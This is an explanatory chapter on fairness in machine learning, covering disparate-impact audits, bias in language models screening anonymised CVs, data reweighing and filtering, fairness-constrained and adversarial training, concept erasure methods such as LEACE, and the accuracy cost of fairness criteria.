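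An auditor can test how much the remaining features reveal about the protected attribute. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) suggests training a second model to predict the attribute from those features and measuring its balanced error rate, which is the average of its error rates for the two groups. Random guessing has a balanced error rate of 50%. In the city example, guessing that every northerner belongs to group A has a rate of 20%, so the address reveals a lot about group membership.

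They connect this score to a guideline from American employment law, the 80% rule, under which a minority's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's. The lender's original model approved 25% of group B and 60% of group A, a ratio of 42%, so it would fail. If β is the share of the minority that a model selects, Feldman and colleagues prove that a model can break the rule only if someone could guess the group with a balanced error rate of at most

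1/2 − β/8

For a lender that approves 25% of group B, the limit is about 47%. If no guesser can do better than that, no model using those features can break the rule at that approval rate. In practice, an auditor can only report that the best available guesser failed, and a stronger one might succeed. The test also weakens as β falls. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group and hiring few of them.

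### Anonymised CVs

Employers delete protected attributes when they strip names and personal details from CVs. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether this stops language models from treating applicants differently. They took 100 job descriptions from Singapore and had a language model write one anonymous CV for each. They then made 40 copies of every CV, adding lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two sexes. For example, a copy might suggest a Malay man by mentioning the Malay language and silat, a martial art, or a Chinese woman by mentioning Mandarin and the guzheng, a kind of zither. The qualifications and work history stayed the same. The researchers gave all 4,100 CVs, counting the originals, to 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

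The models identified the applicants' intended ethnicity and sex with little error. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, they scored 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for sex. They inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages line. Removing it cut Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.97 to 0.13. They inferred sex from several weaker clues. The same model scored 0.47 with only the languages line, 0.77 when activities were added, and 0.98 when volunteering and hobbies were added too. Human reviewers who saw all four lines did about as well, so the anonymisation would not have hidden much from a recruiter either.

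Tan and colleagues then had the models judge the CVs. In one test, a model chose between an altered CV and its original. The difference in win rate between the most and least favoured groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. In the other, the model scored every CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The average difference in this test was 6.3 points. CVs suggesting Chinese men came first most often, and those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants tended to come last. Averaged over both tests, the gap ranged from 3 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 12 for Gemma 3 12B. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably help.

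Some of the added lines could be relevant to a job. A robotics club, for example, might suggest technical ability, so the researchers reran the first test on four models, using CVs that differed from the originals only in the languages line. None of the job descriptions required a particular language. The version listing Mandarin still won most often with all four models, although the gap between languages ranged from under 1 point to 13 points. Robotics clubs therefore can't fully explain the results, but the preference could still reflect Mandarin's likely usefulness at work, because about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and an employer might value the language without asking for it.

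The results show that removing names is not enough to make a model ignore ethnicity. Because the CVs were synthetic and the clues deliberately stereotypical, the results cannot be used to estimate how often real applicants lose out.

### Changing labels and weights

If deleting a column fails, a developer can change what a model learns about each group from the remaining data. The bluntest method is relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging. In their example, a company accepted four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants. Switching one man's label to "rejected" and one woman's to "accepted" gives each sex three acceptances out of five and keeps the total at six. To limit the loss of accuracy, massaging ranks people by their estimated chance of acceptance and then switches the labels of those closest to the borderline.

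Massaging makes sense if prejudiced managers made the original decisions and the borderline cases could have gone either way. For the lender, however, it would mean recording 150 defaulters from group B as having repaid and 150 repayers from group A as having defaulted. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* found that massaging removed some discrimination but sometimes overcorrected, leaving the model biased against the group it had previously favoured.

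Reweighing leaves the records alone and changes how much each one counts during training. Every combination of group and label gets its own weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have a given combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Suppose the lender knows whether each of its 2,000 applicants repaid. Half belong to each group, and 45% of all applicants repaid.

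| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 600 | 22.5% | 30% | 0.75 | 450 |
| Group A, defaulted | 400 | 27.5% | 20% | 1.375 | 550 |
| Group B, repaid | 300 | 22.5% | 15% | 1.5 | 450 |
| Group B, defaulted | 700 | 27.5% | 35% | 0.79 | 550 |

In the weighted data, 45% of northerners and 45% of southerners repay, so a model no longer gains anything by using the address to guess an applicant's group.

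Reweighing is meant to keep the model from learning the gap between 60% and 30%. That is right under the "we're all equal" worldview, which assumes the gap comes from bias in the records. Kamiran and Calders give the example of an employment bureau whose records favour white men for board positions. But if group B really repays half as often as group A, the weights will lead the model to overestimate group B's chances of repaying and underestimate group A's.

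Correcting accurate data can also be justified. Kamiran and Calders imagine a bank that finds ethnicity useful for predicting defaults because it indicates whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage. Using ethnicity this way might be profitable, but it would be illegal discrimination. The bank would then be reweighing its data to comply with the law, and should expect its predictions to get worse.

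The method also has practical limits. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of summaries of bias mitigation methods, notes that the model must be able to use the weights. *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019) describes the method as restricted to one protected attribute with two values and a yes-or-no label. The formula extends to more groups, but each combination of group and label soon contains few records. If only three people in a subgroup repaid their loans, those three records must represent everyone like them.

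### Copying, inventing and collecting examples

If a training method cannot use weights, a developer can get a similar effect by resampling. The lender would drop 150 of group A's repayers and 150 of group B's defaulters, then duplicate 150 of group A's defaulters and 150 of group B's repayers. Uniform sampling chooses these records at random, while preferential sampling, like massaging, starts with the borderline cases.

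Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on real data, changing the training records but not the test records. Massaging and preferential sampling did best, reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy. Discrimination here meant the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions, so the results are evidence of progress towards demographic parity but not towards equalized odds.

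Copying records adds no new information about a group. Synthetic data is meant to address this with new examples, made either by blending the features of similar people or by training a second model to produce plausible records. The new records can fill out a sparse group, but they carry over any errors in the originals. If the originals include only a few older women, the new records are guesses about what other older women are like.

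Collecting real examples works better when the original problem was an unrepresentative sample, as with the smile detector trained on too few images of women. In 2018, after researchers reported high face recognition error rates for dark-skinned women, Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier, cutting error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Because the company also changed the classifier, better data may not account for all of the improvement.

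### Changing the features

Feldman and colleagues introduced the disparate impact remover, which changes the features but keeps the labels. For each feature, it ranks people within their own group, then gives people of the same rank in different groups the same value. If the median income is £40,000 in group A and £30,000 in group B, the remover might record both median earners as having £35,000. The best-paid person in each group stays the best-paid, but income no longer shows which group anyone belongs to. A developer can also adjust the values only partially, which keeps more of the original information and more of the bias.

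The remover needs features whose values can be put in order. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, notes its limits with non-numeric data, whereas massaging and reweighing work with any kind of data. Because the remover adjusts one feature at a time, combinations of features can still reveal which group a person belongs to. After the repair, two groups might have the same spread of incomes and of rents, while high rents still go with low incomes in only one of them.

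Like reweighing, the remover assumes that the differences it erases should not affect predictions. Feldman and colleagues argue that a fall in measured accuracy may be desirable if the old model was accurate only because it reproduced discriminatory decisions. This is a good defence for hiring records, which reflect employers' decisions, but a weaker one for loan repayments.

### Swapping words in text

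In text, the unwanted pattern is often an association between words. Counterfactual augmentation copies sentences and swaps the words that mark a group in the copies. For example, it adds "The engineer finished her report" alongside "The engineer finished his report". The training data then pairs engineers equally often with each pronoun. Balancing the number of sentences about men and women would not achieve this, because the men could all be engineers and the women all receptionists.

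Swapping the genders in training sentences can work very well on a narrow task. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The systems scored about 21 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when the pronoun matched the stereotype for an occupation than when it went against it. Training on gender-swapped sentences and correcting how the systems represented words together removed the gap on the researchers' test and barely affected performance on standard tests.

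Swapping gendered words in training data is easier than swapping markers of race or class, because English has a short list of gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", and no such list exists for race or class. Even with gender, "her" may become "his" or "him" depending on the sentence, and a swap can turn a true sentence about pregnancy into nonsense. Changing a first name may suggest a different ethnicity, but it leaves the neighbourhood, food and dialect in the text unchanged. Swapping also addresses only the associations that someone thought to look for.

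### What filters remove

Developers of language models filter web text to remove abuse and pornography, which should also stop the models from learning some prejudice. A well-known early example is C4, a collection of web pages that Google researchers used to train a model called T5. They dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

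*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the pages that a blocklist had removed from a collection of web text. Only 31% of a sample of these pages fell into largely sexual clusters. Others concerned medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations, including inoffensive ones about same-sex marriage. It removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The paper recommended against using blocklists to filter web text.

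Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, but many are also more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of these newer filters and found this tendency in 13.

Keeping more African American English in the training data would not necessarily give a model a better picture of the people who speak it. Native speakers who reviewed the African American English that remained in C4 judged that about half of it probably did not come from a native speaker. Some of it was advertising by companies imitating the dialect. The reviewers also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but this figure is rough because they agreed little about which ones did.

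Filters also affect women and men differently. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages and counted the mentions of people whose sex and origin they could look up. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The toxicity classifiers, which are meant to detect abusive language, also removed more mentions of women. The "quality" filters, which keep text similar to a trusted collection, removed more mentions of men. The quality filters were also poor at removing abuse. One discarded 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

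Part of the difference between the sexes arises because the filters are meant to remove pornography. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor. A developer may have good reason to remove pornography, but doing so reduces the share of the remaining text that mentions women.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, found a similar pattern for transgender people. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, C4's blocklist accounted for 77% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. Two annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on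 which the systems disagreed, so the filters probably look worse here than they would on a random sample.

These studies are good evidence that filters skew the data, but weaker evidence that filters make models more biased. They counted what the filters removed and did not train matching models with and without the filters. Removing two-fifths of the text in a dialect probably affects how well a model understands it, but these studies did not measure by how much.

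### Why corrected data does not guarantee a fair model

*Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naive Bayes* (2022) cites a proof that a model's predictions can discriminate even when its training data is unbiased, because pre-processing the data cannot handle bias that the learning algorithm introduces.

The lender's case shows another way for this to happen. Suppose its model uses only income, which it records as high or low:

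| Share with a high income | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who repay | 80% | 60% |
| People who default | 40% | 20% |

Reweighing lowers the repayment rate in the training data from 69% to 66% for high earners and raises it from 23% to 26% for low earners. A model that approves anyone with at least an even chance of repaying will therefore approve only the high earners, with or without reweighing. High earners make up 64% of group A and 32% of group B, so the approval gap stays the same even though both groups now have the same weighted repayment rate. To close the gap, the lender would have to change the income data, constrain the training or adjust the decisions afterwards.

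With text, it is also hard to say what the corrected data should look like. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model built on T5 and found that it tended to link Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. In the training text, C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so a developer might reduce the gap by choosing different sources. However, the researchers had not shown that the text caused the model's bias, and they doubted that anyone could control many biases at once this way. For example, a source that treats Arabs and Jews evenly may still be biased about women.

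Most of the methods above also require the developer to know which group each record belongs to. A bank can ask its applicants, at some loss of privacy, but web pages rarely come with their authors' race or age. Dodge and colleagues considered identifying each document's author infeasible and ethically questionable, so they used a classifier that estimates dialect. Deas and colleagues checked the same classifier by having native speakers read some of the documents it had labelled as African American English. Among the documents labelled with the highest confidence, the readers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so a developer who used the classifier to give African American English more weight would also give those lists more weight.

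## What does building fairness into training achieve, and where does it fail?

Reweighing had no effect on the lender's model, which used only income, because training still rewarded it for approving every high earner and refusing everyone else. In-processing methods change what training rewards. A developer can penalise unequal treatment, train a second model to detect it, or optimise the model for the group it serves worst. These methods require the group of each person in the training data, but most do not require it when the finished model makes decisions.

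### Penalties and constraints

Training normally minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. A simple penalty adds the difference between two groups' average losses:

objective = average loss + α × |average loss in group A − average loss in group B|

The developer chooses α, and a higher value makes the model give up more accuracy to narrow the gap. The penalty uses losses rather than error rates because training proceeds by small adjustments, and an error rate does not change until an applicant's score crosses the approval threshold. But equal losses do not guarantee equal error rates. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found that losses were a poor substitute for error rates in large networks.

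A constraint sets a limit instead, such as an approval gap of at most 16 percentage points. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to meet such a limit using ordinary training methods. They set up a game between two algorithms, one that trains models and one that sets the penalty for exceeding the limit.

In the game for the income-only lender, each mistake carries a penalty of 1. The learner starts by approving all 960 high earners, of whom 660 would repay and 300 would default. This makes 360 fewer mistakes than refusing everyone, but it approves 64% of group A and 32% of group B. The gap is too wide, so the other player raises the penalty for each approval in group A and lowers it by the same amount for each approval in group B. The learner then trains a new model with these penalties.

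The high earners include 640 people from group A and 320 from group B, so approving them all adds a penalty of 320 times the surcharge. Once the surcharge passes 1.125, this penalty exceeds the 360 mistakes that approving them avoids, and the learner refuses everyone. That closes the gap, so the surcharge falls and the learner approves high earners again. Eventually it approves them in about half the rounds.

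The final classifier picks one of these models at random for each applicant. A high earner therefore has a 50% chance of a loan, the approval gap is 16 points, and the error rate rises from 27% to 36%. No model that uses only income could have a lower error rate within the limit.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that their classifier comes close to the lowest error that any mixture of the available models could achieve under the constraint. The proof covers demographic parity and equalized odds. It does not cover predictive parity, because the method cannot handle a criterion that depends in this way on who the model approves. The proof allows the classifier to give different answers to two people with identical records. It also assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round, which nobody can ensure for a large neural network.

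The gap may exceed the limit on new applicants because of sampling error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the group. If one group has a hundredth as many records as another, its sampling error is about ten times as large. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including the COMPAS records, using logistic regression and decision trees. In most cases, it greatly reduced disparities when tested on people who were not in the training data.

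A model can satisfy a fairness constraint and still treat groups differently. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel out and the groups' approval rates match. To detect this, he trains a second model to predict each person's group from how much each feature contributed to the decision about them. If the second model predicts better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently.

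### Training against an adversary

Training can also include a model that guesses people's groups. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained a predictor to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000, and an adversary to guess the person's sex from the predictor's output. Each training step improves the adversary's guessing and changes the predictor to make guessing harder.

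The fairness criterion depends on what the adversary receives. If it receives only the prediction, it can guess a person's sex better than chance whenever men and women tend to get different predictions, so defeating it produces demographic parity. If it also receives the person's true income bracket, the prediction helps it only when the model tends to give men and women in the same bracket different predictions, so defeating it produces equalized odds.

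Let L_P be the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's. The gradient ∇ of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so training moves the predictor's internal numbers in the opposite direction to

∇L_P − (projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The ∇L_P term updates the model to make its predictions more accurate. Subtracting the projection removes the part of that update that would affect the adversary, and subtracting α∇L_A makes the adversary's guesses worse.

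On American census records, the results were:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners correctly identified | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Others wrongly classed as high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap in true-positive rates between women and men fell from 8 points to 1, which is close to equalized odds. But the model identified only two more of the 590 high-earning women, and it identified 222 fewer of the 3,256 high-earning men. Equalized odds requires only that the groups' rates match, so a model can meet it by performing worse for one group.

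Adversarial training is also unstable. Zhang and colleagues call it "hard to get right and often touchy", and their early models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They prove that the method works if both models converge and the adversary is optimal, but acknowledge that neural networks rarely meet the proof's assumptions.

### Training for the worst-served group

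Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Making the other groups worse off (levelling down) does not improve this objective.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested a training method that gives more weight to groups with high losses. Their network classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark, and they divided the photographs into four groups by sex and hair colour. Blond men were the rarest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

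Ordinary training produced a network that was 94.8% accurate overall but only 41.1% accurate on its worst group. Group DRO at first did no better, also scoring 41.1% on its worst group. Both networks had learned the training photographs almost perfectly, so no group had much loss left to reduce.

Stopping training early, before the network had memorised the photographs, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3%. Ordinary training with early stopping reached only 25.0%. A strong penalty on large network weights, which also prevents memorisation, gave 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell by up to three points.

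Because everyone in a group has the same hair colour, each group's accuracy is either a true-positive rate or one minus a false-positive rate. If accuracy is at least 88.3% in every group, neither rate can differ between men and women by more than 11.7 points. Group DRO therefore limits violations of equalized odds without requiring the rates to be equal.

### Constraints that fail on new data

Memorisation also undermines fairness penalties. If a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, its error rates on the training data barely differ between groups, so the penalty has little to correct.

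Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, with different penalties for unequal treatment of men and women. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The average gaps between men's and women's AUC were:

| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
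|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Two of the penalties widened the gap on the 234 test images, but with so few images, chance may explain some of the differences. The results on the roughly 45,000 validation images are more reliable. The gap there was small to begin with, and the penalties barely changed it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalties failed to help than that they did harm.

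The same researchers ran a clearer experiment on face recognition, using a network that was less accurate on women. To correct this, they changed the training to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4 on new photographs of people from the training data, but it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 on photographs of people who weren't in that data, so testing only on the first group would have made the method look successful.

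Narrowing one gap can also widen another, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. In the X-ray experiment, the penalty on the difference in losses narrowed the test gap between men and women but widened the gaps between age groups in detecting one condition. On a separate set of faces, the network adjusted for women lost 4.6 points of accuracy on Asian faces, which it had already recognised least well, and 2.6 points on Indian faces.

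Later work has confirmed the problem and suggested remedies. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found that how well fairness carries over to new data depends on both the data and the training algorithm. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes applying fairness training only to a network's final layer, which leaves far fewer parameters to overfit. But *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still no standard way to train large networks under constraints.

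Another approach is to keep enforcing the constraint after training. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a layer to the network that adjusts each batch of outputs until the gap between groups is within a limit. With small batches, this could force poor decisions, for example if a lender had to balance every ten applications. The paper therefore also includes a version that lets single batches exceed the limit and enforces it over time.

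This approach suits demographic parity, which depends only on decisions and group membership. The lender could not enforce equalized odds the same way, because it does not know which new applicants would repay.

### What remains after the adversary fails

Some developers try to remove the protected attribute from a network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from each input before making a decision. They train an adversary to predict the attribute from these numbers, and stop when its predictions are no better than chance.

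Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training actually removes the attribute. They trained networks to predict whether a tweet expressed positive sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to identify the author's race, sex or age. After training, they froze each network and trained a new classifier, of the same design as the adversary, on its representations. The data was balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

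| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The original adversaries' accuracy had fallen to about 50%, but the new classifiers still beat chance every time. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties did not reliably help. Using five adversaries at once cut the new classifier's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but using ten prevented the network from learning the task at all. The new classifiers may have succeeded partly because rare words, such as dialect spellings, appeared too seldom in training for the network to learn to hide what they reveal.

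These results show that an adversary's failure to detect an attribute is weak evidence that the attribute is gone. They do not establish that the networks' decisions depended on race, and the race labels were estimates based on dialect and location.

Even when an adversary fails, the decisions may not be fair. Cherepanova and colleagues used one to hide sex in their face recognition system, and accuracy at identifying sex fell from 97% to about chance. Altering the representations of women widened the gap in face recognition accuracy between men and women from 4.6 points to 8.4. Altering those of men instead narrowed the gap to 1.8 points but lowered recognition accuracy for both sexes.

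### Removing gender from word embeddings

Other researchers tried to remove the attribute directly. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, with related words close together. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that embeddings reproduced gender stereotypes and proposed a geometric correction. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, it takes pairs such as "he" and "she" and uses the differences between them to find a gender direction, g. If g has length 1, the gender component of a word x can be removed by calculating

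x − (x · g)g

"Doctor" then lies no closer to "he" than to "she". Words such as "mother" should keep their gender, so the method also needs a list of words that are gendered by definition.

Zhang and colleagues used the same gender direction in an adversarial experiment. They asked a model to complete the analogy "he is to she as doctor is to". Its top answers were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" before debiasing, and "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" afterwards. "Nurse" stayed first because it was the closest word to "doctor" in that embedding, regardless of gender.

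Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the bias survived such corrections, although a test using the removed direction no longer detected it. "Nurse" was no longer especially close to "she", but it was still close to other stereotypically female jobs, such as "receptionist". A classifier could still identify which words had been associated with women.

Iterative nullspace projection removes more. A developer trains a linear classifier to recover the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats the process with a new classifier. This can destroy a lot of other information. In one experiment with parts of speech, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions from the representations of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and a classifier could still partly recover the parts of speech.

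### What LEACE proves

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) replaced this repeated search with a formula. It starts from a proof that linear classifiers cannot learn to detect a group if and only if every group has the same average representation.

A linear classifier's score is w · x + b, where x is the representation and w and b are learned. A group's average score therefore depends only on its average x, so if the groups have the same average x, they get the same average score whatever w and b are. Under standard convex loss functions, a linear classifier trying to predict group membership then cannot do better than giving everyone the same prediction.

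LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

W rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE removes at most one direction when there are two groups, and it removed 17 in the parts-of-speech experiment.

Groups with equal averages can still differ greatly. Suppose each person is represented by a single number, which is 50 for everyone in group A, 20 for half of group B and 80 for the other half. Both groups average 50, so LEACE would change nothing. But a nonlinear model can identify everyone's group by checking whether the number is 50, and a cut-off at 60 would approve half of group B and nobody in group A. The proof concerns average scores, so it does not guarantee equal approval rates once someone applies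 a threshold.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using BERT's representations to predict each person's profession. After LEACE altered the representations, linear classifiers could identify sex from them no better than chance. The typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the altered representations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing most of the reduction.

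LEACE equalises the averages for all men and all women, whereas the true-positive gap compares men and women in the same profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equalising the averages conflicts with closing this gap. When base rates differ, this is the same conflict as the one between demographic parity and equalized odds. A linear score that met both aims would have the same average for repayers and defaulters, so it would not help the lender tell them apart.

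The same study applied LEACE to photographs of faces and tested how well classifiers could recover the erased features, such as whether someone was smiling. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On new photographs it reached about 0.55, because the proof holds only for the data used to fit the method. A small neural network reached between 0.86 and 0.90, so nearly all of the information was still available to a nonlinear model.

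He and colleagues also offer a version that equalises the averages separately for each true outcome. For the lender, this would mean equalising them among people who repay and, separately, among people who default. This version is closer to equalized odds and preserves more of the information needed for the task. In a test on chest X-rays, it was no better than LEACE at stopping nonlinear models.

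### Erasure that resists nonlinear models

Belrose and colleagues suspected that no method could prevent every nonlinear model from recovering the attribute without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the developer knew in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the data could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and removing it would be at least as hard as breaking the encryption.

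Newer methods can also hide the attribute from the nonlinear models they were tested on. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection meant to make the groups' whole distributions match, which would remove the difference between a group with values of 50 and a group with a mixture of 20s and 80s. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually and track how much useful information is lost. They lose less when the representations come from more capable models, which separate the attribute from other information more cleanly.

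Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which no model, linear or nonlinear, can recover a protected attribute after erasure. They train one network to compress each representation and another to rebuild it from the compressed version and the attribute. Under their assumptions, erasure is perfect if the rebuilding is exact and the compressed version is statistically independent of the attribute. A developer can measure how exact the rebuilding is, but independence is harder to confirm because, as with Feldman and colleagues' audit, a stronger model might recover the attribute when the one tested could not.

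## How much accuracy does reducing bias cost?

Several of the methods described so far made a model fairer but less accurate. When the income-only lender halved its approval gap, for example, its error rate rose from 27% to 36%. A fairness constraint only narrows the set of models a developer can choose from, so with fixed data and labels, the best model that satisfies the constraint can't be more accurate than the best model overall. The two can be equally accurate, though, and the size of any difference depends heavily on the fairness criterion.

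### What a perfect model would lose

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. If 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B would repay, even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly could meet this requirement only by making mistakes. If it approves a share r of each group, with r between 30% and 60%, it must refuse at least 600 − 1,000r people in group A who would repay and approve at least 1,000r − 300 people in group B who would default. These minimums add up to 300 for any r in that range and to more outside it, so at least 300 of the 2,000 decisions must be wrong.

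Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule. Under demographic parity,

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|

A model's approval rate in a group can differ from the group's base rate only if the model is wrong about some members, so the difference is never larger than the error rate. If the approval rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For the lender that difference is 30 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. By the same reasoning, allowing the approval rates to differ by 10 points lowers the minimum sum of the error rates from 30 points to 20.

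The bound does not depend on group size. If 1,900 applicants came from group A and 100 from group B, the lender could approve 60% of each group, make no mistakes in group A, and wrongly approve 30 defaulters in group B. Its error rate would be 30% in group B but only 1.5% overall.

The bound is also less informative about models that already make mistakes. The lender's original model makes 430 errors, well over 300, so the bound alone doesn't show that demographic parity would make it less accurate.

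Equalized odds, by contrast, does not reduce the accuracy of a perfect model. An imperfect model usually loses some accuracy, but Hardt and colleagues point out that their criterion becomes easier to meet as predictions improve.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest way to measure how much accuracy a real model loses by meeting a fairness criterion is to leave the model unchanged and adjust how the lender uses its scores. Hardt and colleagues proposed this post-processing method, in which the lender sets a separate approval threshold for each group. Lowering group B's threshold approves more of its applicants who would repay and more who would default. Many pairs of thresholds satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity, so the lender picks the pair with the fewest errors or the highest profit.

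Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because a single threshold per group has to match both the true and false positive rates, and often no acceptable pair of thresholds does. The lender can then use two thresholds within a group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random for those in between.

A lender that has only yes-or-no decisions can still use a version of the method, by reversing some decisions at random. Applied to the lender's original model, with as few errors as possible, it gives these results:

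| Criterion | Repayers approved (A / B) | Defaulters approved (A / B) | Errors in 2,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 60% | 30% / 10% | 430 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% / 60% | 22.5% / 10% | 520 |
| Equalized odds | 67% / 67% | 25% / 25% | 575 |
| Demographic parity | 33% / 60% | 12.5% / 10% | 640 |

To satisfy equalized odds, the lender refuses one in six of the group A applicants it would have approved, and approves one in six of the group B applicants it would have refused. If it had a score for each applicant, it could do better by turning down the least promising applicants instead of random ones.

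Hardt and colleagues found the same order of costs in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They imagined a lender that profits only from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared its profit under each rule with the highest profit possible. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum, but black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The order is more informative than the exact percentages, because to make the differences easier to see, they counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on a new loan.

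They also proved that if a score is close to the best possible estimate of each person's chances, thresholds on that score perform nearly as well as the best method that meets the same criterion.

The main objection is that two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. American law restricts this. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. Most in-processing methods need to know people's groups only during training, which may make them easier to defend in court.

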